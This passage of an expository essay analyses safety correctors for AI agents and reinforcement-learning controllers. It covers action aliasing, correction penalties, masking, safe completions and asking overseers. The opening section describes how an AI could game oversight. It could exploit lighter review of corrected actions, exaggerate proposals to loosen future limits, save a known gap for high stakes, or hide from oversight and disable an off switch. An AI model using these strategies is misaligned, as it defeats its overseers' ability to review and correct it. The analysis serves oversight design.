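The reachability proof also assumes that a proposal matters to the AI only through the action that takes effect. This assumption fails if reviewers check corrected actions less often than direct proposals. Suppose an AI wants to notify the owner and delete the records without a backup, which the rules allow but a human reviewer would stop. Reviewers look at 60% of direct proposals but only 10% of corrected ones, because they assume the corrector has already dealt with any problem. If the AI proposes the plan directly, it succeeds 40% of the time. If it proposes to delete the records without notifying anyone, knowing that the corrector will add the notice, it succeeds 90% of the time. The advantage disappears if the chance of review depends only on the final action.

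The AI also has a reason to exaggerate if its proposals influence future rules. Suppose an overseer treats frequent corrections as a sign that a spending limit of 100 is too strict, and each month moves the limit a tenth of the way towards the average proposal. An AI that wants to spend 120 and always proposes 120 raises next month's limit to 102. If it always proposes 500, it raises the limit to 140. Under nearest-point correction, exaggerating doesn't reduce what the AI can spend this month, which is 100 in either case. If the corrector refused excessive proposals, the AI would have to give up this month's spending to influence next month's limit.

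When overseers tighten the rules after each harmful proposal, an AI that has found a gap in them may gain by not using it until the stakes are high. An AI may also be able to influence the corrector itself. Langlois and Everitt describe an incentive to move to situations where corrections are less restrictive, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance.

### Ignoring the proposal

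A corrector could remove the AI's influence by always choosing the acceptable action that the overseer values most. It would have to ignore even acceptable proposals, because otherwise the AI could still get any action in *S* by proposing it.

A corrector that ignores the AI also loses the AI's information about the situation. Suppose a machine needs between 0 and 10 litres of coolant a minute, and the overseer considers every amount in that range equally likely. The AI can measure the exact need but always prefers to supply *b* litres more. If the overseer's loss is the square of the error, a corrector that ignores the AI should always supply 5 litres, for an average loss of 8.3. If the AI chooses freely, the loss is *b*². The overseer can also let the AI choose any amount up to a cap. For *b* up to 5, the best cap is 10 − *b*, which gives an average loss of *b*² − 2*b*³/15.

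| AI's bias, in litres | AI chooses freely | AI chooses up to the best cap | Corrector ignores the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

When the AI's bias is small, ignoring the AI causes a much larger loss than the bias does. Ignoring the AI is better than giving it a free choice once the bias exceeds about 2.9 litres, but the cap does at least as well as ignoring the AI until the bias exceeds 5 litres.

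Economists study the same problem when a manager relies on an informed but biased employee. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that if the manager can't make payments depend on the decision, designing a decision rule amounts to choosing a set of decisions and letting the employee pick from it. When the two parties' preferences are similar enough, the best set is an interval. The overseer of an AI that anticipates corrections is in much the same position, and can limit the AI's influence by narrowing *S* but not by changing the distance. In the coolant example, nearest-point correction is a convenient way to enforce the cap. An AI that wants more than the cap allows gets the cap, which is also what it would have chosen from the acceptable range, so it has no reason to misstate what it wants.

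## How learning systems adapt to being corrected

An AI that understands its corrector can get any acceptable action carried out by proposing it. A system that is still learning has to discover this by trial and error, and corrections can hide some of the evidence it needs. In reinforcement learning, when a corrector replaces an action, the reward depends on the replacement, so all proposals corrected to the same action earn the same reward.

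### Proposals that earn the same reward

Correction can cause action aliasing, in which different unsafe proposals become the same safe action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if the acceptable set is convex and the distance is Euclidean, correction moves all unsafe proposals along a line perpendicular to the boundary to the point where the line meets it. A proposal slightly over the limit and one far over it then have the same results, so the rewards give the learner no information about which was closer to being safe.

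The distance decides which proposals share a correction. In the earlier power example, two buildings shared a line that could carry 5 units.

| Proposal | Euclidean distance | Squared changes with weights 1 and 4 | Absolute changes with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3, 2) | (2.4, 2.6) | (2, 3) |
| (5, 4) | (3, 2) | (1.8, 3.2) | (1, 4) |
| (7, 3) | (4.5, 0.5) | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| (8, 4) | (4.5, 0.5) | (2.4, 2.6) | (1, 4) |

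With Euclidean distance, (4, 3) earns the same reward as (5, 4). With weighted squares it earns the same as (8, 4), and with weighted absolute changes it earns the same as (7, 3).

Aliasing can trap a learner that improves by small steps. Suppose the reward is highest at (2, 1), which is well within the limit, and falls off equally in every direction. The learner proposes (5, 4), and the Euclidean corrector changes this to (3, 2). If the learner lowers both requests by 0.1, towards (2, 1), the correction is still (3, 2), so the reward doesn't change. If it shifts power from one building to the other, the reward falls. The learner therefore keeps proposing (5, 4). Using different weights in the distance would only change the direction in which the reward is flat.

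Aliasing is worse at a corner of the acceptable region. If the rules instead cap the first building at 3 units and the second at 2, every proposal above both caps is corrected to (3, 2), so a small change to the proposal in any direction leaves the reward the same. But aliasing does less harm when the best acceptable action is on the boundary, as it is when the goal is as much power as possible, because the learner can reach that action without ever making a safe proposal.

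### Correcting in the environment or in the policy

Many learning systems combine a policy, which proposes actions, with a critic, which estimates how much long-run reward each action will bring. Training adjusts the policy along the gradient, the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of adding a corrector to such a system.

One approach is to treat the corrector as part of the environment. The critic then learns the value of proposals, including unsafe ones. A perfect critic would give the same value to all proposals that share a correction, so the gradient in the unsafe region would have no component perpendicular to the boundary. Real critics are approximate, and their errors can create a slope that happens to lead the policy out of that region.

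The other is to make the corrector the last step of the policy. The critic then evaluates only corrected actions, which avoids the flat region. But to update the policy, the software has to calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the correction. In the power example with Euclidean distance, changing an unsafe proposal by (*d*₁, *d*₂) changes the correction by

((*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2).

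This is zero whenever *d*₁ = *d*₂, so that part of the gradient vanishes however good or bad the critic is.

The zero is correct because a small change makes no difference, but the gradient can't show that a larger one would. Gros and colleagues had already derived this effect in 2020, and warned that a method that ignores it will generally compute the wrong gradient for the corrected policy. They also found that when a policy chooses actions at random, correction concentrates probability on the boundary, where the usual gradient formula fails. Their solution combines the probability of the original proposal with the value of the corrected action.

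Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best policy earns the same reward in both arrangements. For some algorithms with random policies, every training update is also the same. The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same situation.

They tested this on four simulated tasks: stabilising a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. With TD3, a deterministic algorithm, the two arrangements did about equally well on the pendulum, but correcting in the policy was clearly worse on the other tasks. Its average returns (total rewards) were −66.3 against −49.4 for the quadrotor, −51.3 against −34.2 for navigation, and −26.5 against −16.1 for energy. Several training runs never converged. With A2C, an algorithm that uses random policies, the arrangements gave identical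 results, as the theory predicts.

Correcting in the environment can also fail. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained systems this way to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four of ten runs never learned the task, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the corrector turned 55% of the possible proposals into a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range of proposals, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

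Whether a system learns to take corrections into account also depends on whether the reward in its training data is assigned to the proposed action or the corrected one. If it is assigned to the proposal, the system learns what happens after correction. Assigning it to the corrected action teaches the system what that action does, but the critic then has to estimate the value of unsafe proposals without data on them. Langlois and Everitt found that some standard algorithms eventually ignore corrections, while others learn to avoid corrections that reduce their reward.

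### Putting a price on corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If *r* is the reward for the corrected action, the learner receives

*r* − *w* *d*(*a*, C(*a*))²,

where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. In the power example, the Euclidean penalty is 2*w* for (4, 3) and 8*w* for (5, 4), so the learner now has a reason to move towards the limit. With a *w* of 0.3, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's failed runs recovered, while a *w* of 1 only partly restored one of them. When they credited corrected actions instead of proposals, one run in ten still failed despite the penalty.

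In theory, no penalty weight makes the best policy worse, because instead of making an unsafe proposal, the system could propose the corrected action directly, get the same result and avoid the penalty. For this reason, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, expect that an ideal learner would end up making only safe proposals. In practice, the weight matters a great deal in Markgraf and colleagues' results. The table gives average returns with the corrector in the environment; closer to zero is better.

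| Task and algorithm | No penalty | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Navigation, TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Energy, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
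| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Navigation, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Energy, A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

The penalty helped most where aliasing had been severe. A2C's pendulum controller needed about 170 corrections per episode without a penalty and fewer than one with a *w* of 0.5. TD3's pendulum controller rarely needed correcting, and the penalty made it worse. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, stronger penalties increased A2C's corrections from 57 per episode to 100. One likely reason penalties can do harm is that a learner has to try variations on its current action. Near a limit, some of these variations break the rule and incur the penalty, so the learner may avoid actions it needs to explore.

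When the corrector is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing part of the gradient, so designers penalise the size of the correction directly when they update the policy. This penalty covers only the current correction, and it can push a proposal to the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues instead use a second critic to estimate the total of all future penalties, which can lead the policy to safe actions away from the boundary. With the better of these two remedies and the best weight for each task, TD3's returns improved to −7.5 on the pendulum, −44.3 on the quadrotor, −26.1 in navigation and −12.6 in energy management. These returns roughly matched or beat the best results with the corrector in the environment, but training took about 3 to 12 times as long.

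The distance now also sets the penalty for an unsafe proposal. With a single linear limit, this adds little, because changing the weights in the distance has the same effect on the penalty as changing *w*. In the power example, the squared distance to the nearest acceptable action is 0.5 times the square of the excess with Euclidean distance, and 0.8 times the square of the excess with weights of 1 and 4.

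With several limits, the weights determine how heavily each violation is penalized relative to the others. Suppose again that the first building has a cap of 3 and the second a cap of 2. With weights of 1 and 4, a proposal that exceeds only the second cap by one unit receives four times the penalty of one that exceeds only the first by one unit. If the programmer chose those weights to divide cuts fairly, they may be wrong for teaching the system which violations to avoid. Kushwaha and Biron divide each change by half of the control's range, so their penalties depend on the equipment's limits, as rescaled corrections do.

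Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that the size of a correction measures how unsafe the action was. That is true only if the distance reflects harm. A command that deletes every customer's records may be only four characters away from a harmless one, so a system penalized by edit distance would receive only a small penalty for proposing it.

### Smoother flights

Penalties can also reduce *chattering*, in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and the corrector keeps stopping it, so the machine jerks back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers in simulation, then flew a small quadrotor in a figure of eight with the corrector switched on for every flight. Controllers trained without a corrector or a penalty averaged a return of 263.5 out of a possible 375. Training with the corrector, safe starting positions and a *w* of 1 raised this to 316.1.

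The measure of how sharply the commands changed fell from 237 for the controllers trained without either to 200 with a *w* of 1 and 154 with a *w* of 10. The stronger penalty lowered the return slightly, to 305.5. However, controllers trained without a corrector but with a fixed penalty for breaking a limit had the smoothest flights, at 144, and a return of 311.7. The main advantage of training with the corrector was safety during training, when controllers trained with it and a *w* of 1 broke a limit in 6.3% of steps, compared with 14.3% for those with the fixed penalty.

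### Training under the most permissive filter

With the perfect (most permissive) filter that Oh and colleagues describe, however, a system stays safe throughout training. It also loses no performance in the long run if it learns the best policy under the filter. Oh and colleagues prove that the best possible performance under this filter equals that of the best safe policy, and that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges under it.

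The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect, doesn't change, and stays on after training. It also assumes that the starting situations are safe, that the environment and rewards don't change over time, and that the rewards are bounded.

The theorem is compatible with the aliasing results because it describes where learning ends up if it converges, not how quickly or whether a particular algorithm converges. In the power example, a learner that takes only small steps stays at (5, 4), while one that tries enough different proposals will eventually try (2, 1) and find that it earns more. Convergence guarantees usually require this kind of thorough exploration. Algorithms that train neural networks by following gradients generally have no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't rule out failures like those on the cart and pole.

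The theorem doesn't depend on distance either, since a perfect filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe one. In their experiments, Oh and colleagues used a fallback action instead of the nearest safe action. Every unsafe proposal in the same situation therefore had the same result, which is the most extreme form of aliasing. Yet their simulated cars learned to reach a goal and to circle inside a walled area at least as well as cars trained by two standard methods without a filter. With the stricter of two filters, which used simulation to check whether the car could still stop safely, no car broke a rule in any of five training runs per task. So aliasing alone doesn't prevent learning. How easily a learner can find safe proposals by chance probably matters more. That may have been hard on the cart and pole, where more than half the range led to one action.

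Real filters usually block some safe actions too, and the system can't learn to take those, however long it trains.

### Taking the corrector away

Without a penalty, the reward gives a system no reason to make safe proposals. A proposal of (13, 12) earns as much as a proposal of (3, 2) if the corrector changes the first to the second. The system may therefore do well in training while proposing actions that would be disastrous without the corrector.

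Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this by switching the corrector off in simulation. The highest possible return was 250.

| How they trained the controller | Return with the corrector | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No corrector, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Corrector, *w* = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Corrector, *w* = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Corrector, *w* = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Corrector, *w* = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

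The controller that performed best with the corrector was almost useless without it. With a *w* of 10 or more, removing the corrector made almost no difference to the average return. But all of these controllers broke limits when the corrector was off, although stronger penalties reduced the number of violations. The return measured only how well the drone followed its path, and the path went slightly outside the permitted area.

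Kushwaha and Biron trained systems with both a corrector and a penalty, then measured how often they broke the corrector's limits with it turned off. Their quadrotors did so in an average of at most 2.1% of episodes on any task. On the task with the 2.1% rate, systems trained with neither a corrector nor a penalty broke a limit in 39.2% of episodes, so the quadrotors had learned a good deal from being corrected. Results for the cart and pole were mixed. When the task was to keep the pole steady, systems broke a limit in 29.5% of episodes with the corrector removed, compared with 32.4% for systems that had never had one. When the cart also had to follow a path, the rates were 15.3% and 58.0%.

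Two simulated running robots relied on the corrector much more than the quadrotors did. Without it, they broke their speed limit in 80% and 84% of episodes. The difference may come from how often the task pushes a system towards its limits. The quadrotors were close to a limit in at most 3% of steps, compared with 69% and 99% for the two runners, which earned more reward by going faster. A designer therefore can't assume that a system will stay safe without its corrector just because a similar system did on another task.

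Even the quadrotors learned to stay within only the limits the corrector enforced. On the two tasks where they flew in three dimensions, the corrector didn't cover some limits on speed, angle and rotation. Systems trained with it broke at least one limit in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps, about as often as systems trained without it (7.0% and 12.2%). When Kushwaha and Biron added a separate penalty that covered all the limits, violations fell to 0.0%, but returns also fell slightly, from 223 to 219 and from 213 to 204.

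## When to refuse, replace or ask instead of correcting

The case for nearest-point correction depends on the proposal being good apart from the violation. The size of the correction is some evidence of whether it is. If an agent forgot a backup, its plan needs one change, but a plan that needs five changes probably has a more serious problem than an oversight.

### A limit on distance

Suppose 90% of the unacceptable proposals at a company are good plans with small mistakes and 10% are bad plans. Bad plans usually need more changes to become acceptable.

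| Changes needed | Share of slips | Share of bad plans | Chance that the plan is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 18% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 50% | 53% |

If correcting a slip is worth 10, correcting a bad plan is worth −30 and refusing is worth 0, the corrector should refuse when the chance of a bad plan is above 25%. In this example, it should correct proposals that need one or two changes and refuse the rest.

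A limit on the size of corrections can help even when the proposal is a slip. If an agent types 4,000 instead of 400 and payments may not exceed 500, the nearest acceptable payment is 500, which is still 100 too much. If the payment is refused instead, the agent can check the bill again.

If a corrector refuses proposals that are too far from the nearest acceptable action, the choice of distance affects which ones it refuses. Suppose one building may use at most 3 units of power and another at most 2. The proposal (5, 2) exceeds the first cap by 2 units, and (3, 3.5) exceeds the second by 1.5. With Euclidean distance and a limit of 1.75, the corrector refuses (5, 2) and corrects (3, 3.5). With weights of 1 and 4 on the squared differences, the distances become 2 and 3, so a corrector with a limit of 2.5 corrects (5, 2) and refuses (3, 3.5). No limit on the weighted distance would reproduce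 the first corrector's decisions, because the two distances rank the proposals in opposite orders.

A limit also misses bad plans that break the rules only slightly. Correcting the fraudulent email to 5,000 pensioners required changing only the number of recipients. And an AI that anticipates the corrector can keep its proposals within the limit.

### Revision that may reject its input

Belief revision has its own form of refusal, because people shouldn't believe everything they hear. In *screened revision*, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, a person has some protected beliefs and ignores any information that contradicts them. A corrector could similarly have a list of features it must not change, such as who receives a payment. It could then refuse, without measuring any distance, if every acceptable action changes one of those features.

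*Credibility-limited revision* is closer to a distance limit. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) describes a reviser with a ranked set of credible worlds, which includes all those that fit the old beliefs. If the new information is true in at least one credible world, the reviser moves to the highest-ranked worlds where it is true. Otherwise, the reviser keeps the old beliefs. For a corrector, the credible worlds become the actions within some distance *r* of the proposal.

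Under one postulate, a reviser who accepts a piece of information must also accept anything more general. For actions, this means that a corrector that corrects a proposal under strict rules must also correct it under looser ones. A distance limit meets this requirement because adding acceptable actions can't make the nearest one further away.

The parallel with belief revision fails when the input is rejected. In belief revision, rejecting the input leaves the old beliefs in place, which *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes as giving up Success to keep Consistency. A corrector that copied this would reject the rules and let the unsafe proposal through, so an AI could get a forbidden action past it by making the action extreme enough. The corrector has to reject the proposal instead. Rules do contain mistakes, and if someone types 5 instead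 of 500 as the limit on email recipients, many ordinary emails will suddenly need large corrections. The corrector should report that pattern to a person without waiving the rule.

If doing nothing is always acceptable, a distance limit is equivalent to placing "do nothing" at distance *r* from every unacceptable proposal. The corrector still follows a ranking, so the theorem about consistent correctors still applies. The designer can choose *r* by asking how bad a correction would have to be before refusing was better. This is better than counting features, which puts "do nothing" one change away from a one-step plan and ten changes away from a ten-step plan, although refusing may be equally harmful in both cases.

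Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, add a response between accepting new information and rejecting it. The reviser accepts highly credible information. When the information is less credible, the reviser gives up the belief that contradicts it but doesn't adopt the new information. A corrector could treat a medium-sized correction similarly, holding back the disputed steps and carrying out the others, but only when waiting is safe.

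### Replacement and masking

Engineers have two other common ways to deal with unsafe actions. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal, and *masking* lets the controller choose only among safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared both with projection by training controllers to balance a pendulum and to steady a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, and on the pendulum most of them performed about equally well.

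The table shows the quadrotor results after training without a penalty for corrections. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps in which the corrector intervened.

| Algorithm | Projection | Replacement with a random safe action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.31 (47%) | −0.39 (23%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.34 (46%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) |
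| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.15 (5%) |

Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one did better than projecting it to the nearest safe one for four of the five algorithms. Replacing it with a backup controller's action scored within 0.04 of projection for PPO, TD3 and SAC. Masking did better than both projection and random replacement for TD3 (−0.16) but worse than both for continuous PPO (−0.43).

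Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection did poorly because it puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave hardly any. Another likely reason is that an untrained controller's proposals are close to random, so they contain nothing worth preserving. The result is therefore weaker evidence about correcting a competent AI that only occasionally proposes something unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues don't recommend projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation, such as a control barrier function.

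Their masking method could handle only box-shaped safe sets. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended masking to other convex sets in three ways. The *ray mask* shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the permitted set. If commands run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are permitted, it halves every command. Different proposals still lead to different actions, which avoids action aliasing, but the mask also changes acceptable proposals and so violates Vacuity. The *generator mask* gives the controller new coordinates that cover only the permitted actions. The *distributional mask* conditions the controller's choice on the permitted set, as a corrector can condition a language model on acceptable replies.

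Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with random replacement on four simulated tasks. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Steady a quadrotor in two dimensions | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Steady a quadrotor in three dimensions | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
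| Walk within a power limit | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to test |

Masking performed clearly better on two tasks and made little difference on the quadrotors. So the earlier benchmark's finding in favor of replacement doesn't hold for every task, although Stolz and colleagues didn't test projection. Masking also requires the software to compute the whole set of permitted actions before the controller acts, while replacement needs only one safe action.

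A fixed fallback can cause its own problems, such as making a robot brake sharply again and again. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) kept an emergency stop but tried to change actions before they triggered it. They tested two methods. Random replacement drew random actions until it found a safe one. Projection looked for a safe position close to where the robot was heading, so it measured distance between positions instead of commands. When a robot arm worked near a person, both methods cut emergency stop interventions from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement didn't reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly.

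In their navigation tasks, projection was much better than random replacement at preventing emergency stops, because random draws often failed to find a safe action. Random replacement seems to suit situations where safe actions are common, and searching near the proposal those where safe actions are rare but the proposal is roughly right. Designers can also combine the methods. Krasowski and colleagues describe a system by Shao and colleagues that tries random actions near an unsafe proposal, takes the closest safe one, and uses a fallback if none is safe. The size of the search region limits how far the chosen action can be from the proposal.

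The result also depends on whether a filter corrects only the next command or the whole planned path. In simulations for *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a loader whose filter corrected only the next command jerked back and forth at the first obstacle and never got past it. A filter that penalised departures from the whole planned path kept the commands smooth.

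### From refusals to safe completions

Developers long trained language models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced this method for GPT-5. The paper gives two differently worded requests for the same information, the specifications of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the other.

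The new training judges the answer instead of the request. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer follows the safety policy, and another, *h*, how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. GPT-5 declined to give specifications for the circuit, but referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

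That answer keeps the topic and a legitimate purpose the user might have, but almost none of o3's text or technical content. A corrector that made the smallest edit to o3's answer might have removed a few numbers and left most of the design. Safe completion in effect measures closeness to what the user may legitimately need, which requires a guess about the user. When a user states a harmful purpose, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information it would otherwise allow.

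Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two models in each pair on 2,000 prompts.

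| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

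However, the reward doesn't strictly enforce the policy. A fully safe overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. A more detailed answer that breaks the policy slightly, with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7, earns 0.63. A corrector with a fixed acceptable set would never return the second answer. In the controlled comparison, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

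The Center for Countering Digital Hate found more serious problems when it sent GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o 120 prompts each about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. GPT-4o refused some requests that GPT-5 answered, including one for a fictional suicide note. The gap in harmful answers is small enough to be partly chance, and the test can't show whether safe completions caused it. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect improvements it made in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations rated the updated GPT-5 92% compliant with the company's standards, and the previous version 27%. So the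 earlier version had a serious weakness in this area. For someone in crisis, a partial answer that stays close to the request may be worse than a refusal that directs them to help.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of safe cybersecurity requests at one risk threshold. Across the closed models tested, 99.5% of refusals came from providers' filters and switches to another model. Partial answers aren't necessarily cautious. *RefusalBench* (2026) examined 540 partial answers to biology questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and found safety-related reasons for only 32.4% of them. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), the model refuses the same requests as before but explains why and suggests alternatives.

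### Learning a distance from people's choices

Designers can also look for a better distance. They can take the weights from a value function, but the overseer may not have one written down. It is easier to show people two corrections and ask which they would choose.

A standard model of such choices, the logit model, assumes that the probability of choosing correction *x* over correction *y* is

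1 / (1 + exp(*d*(*a*, *x*) − *d*(*a*, *y*))).

If two corrections are equally far from the original proposal, people choose each one half the time. Suppose employees judge corrections to the deletion plan, and each changed feature adds a fixed amount to the distance.

- 73% prefer backing up to cancelling, so changing the deletion costs about 1 more than changing the backup.
- 62% prefer backing up to notifying, so changing the notification costs about 0.5 more than changing the backup.
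- 62% prefer cancelling to backing up and notifying together, so the costs of the backup and the notification add up to about 0.5 more than the cost of the deletion.

Solving these equations gives weights of 2 for the deletion, 1 for the backup and 1.5 for the notification. Backing up and then deleting is the nearest correction.

If the designer asks which correction is *closer*, people may judge by superficial resemblance. Asking which they would *choose* reveals more about what they value, though the answer may depend on how much they like the original plan. The model also treats disagreement as random variation around a shared view. The 73% might instead be engineers who always want a backup, and the other 27% privacy staff who never do. The learned costs would then describe a compromise that suits neither group, so the designer should check whether the same people keep making the same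 choices.

### What recourse shows about hidden assumptions

Banks face a similar problem when a model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks what would have changed the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* answers this question with a similar application that the model would accept. Research on *algorithmic recourse* studies how people can use such answers to get a better decision. Finding the similar application is a nearest-point correction in which the applicant's details are the proposal.

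In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan show that these explanations depend on easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that software can put different features on a common scale using only the training data.

Dividing each change by how much it typically varies between applicants doesn't account for how hard the change is for a particular applicant. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and time in a job by five years, a £10,000 raise counts the same as five more years in the job. For someone who cares for a relative and can't work longer hours, the raise may be impossible, while staying in the job only takes time. For someone about to lose their job, it may be the other way round.

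The explanations also assume that a feature matters only to the loan decision, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may have to move away from family. Barocas and colleagues warn that the method gives decision makers unchecked power, since they choose which changes to recommend.

A designer who scales an agent's actions by past records makes the same assumption about common scales. If nearly every past plan included a notice but only half included a backup, this method would treat changing the notice as a large change and changing the backup as a small one, whatever the consequences. A corrector's choice also takes effect unless someone stops it, whereas an applicant can ignore bad advice from a bank.

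*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests that giving people several explanations, each based on a different measure of closeness, is often more informative than giving them one based on a preferred distance. An applicant can then choose the change that suits them.

### Asking when the distances disagree

A corrector can apply the same idea by computing the nearest action under several plausible distances. If they agree, it makes the correction. If they disagree, it asks the overseer. For the deletion plan, the distances from this and earlier sections give these results:

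| Distance from the proposal | Nearest correction |
|---|---|
| Number of changed features | Cancel, back up or notify |
| The same, with the three tables listed separately | Back up or notify |
| Weights of 1 for deletion, 2 for backup and 3 for notification | Cancel |
| Costs learned from employees' choices | Back up |
| Difference in outcomes, counting records and notices | Notify |

No correction is nearest under all five distances, so the corrector should ask whether the company should keep the records, delete them but keep a copy, or delete them permanently and tell the owner. The question should describe these consequences instead of the distances.

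Asking takes time. Suppose the designer thinks the overseer is equally likely to want cancelling, backing up or notifying, and a wrong choice carries a penalty of 30. Guessing then carries an average penalty of 20, so asking is better if the penalty for the delay is less than 20. When a car is about to hit an obstacle, there is no time to ask, so its designers have to settle the question in advance.

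When actions are numbers, different distances rarely give exactly the same correction, so the designer needs to set a tolerance. In the power example, the hospital got 2 units under one distance and 2.6 under another. Whether to ask about that difference depends on what the hospital would do with the extra 0.6 units.

The designer also has to decide which distances are plausible. The 0-or-1 distance constantly produces ties, so including it would make the corrector keep asking, and people who receive too many questions may start approving answers without reading them. If all the distances were similar, the corrector would ask too rarely. Even when varied distances agree, they may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the plan's only adjustable feature were the length of its mailing list, every distance in the table would reduce the fraudulent email to 500 recipients, and the corrector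 would send it without asking anyone.
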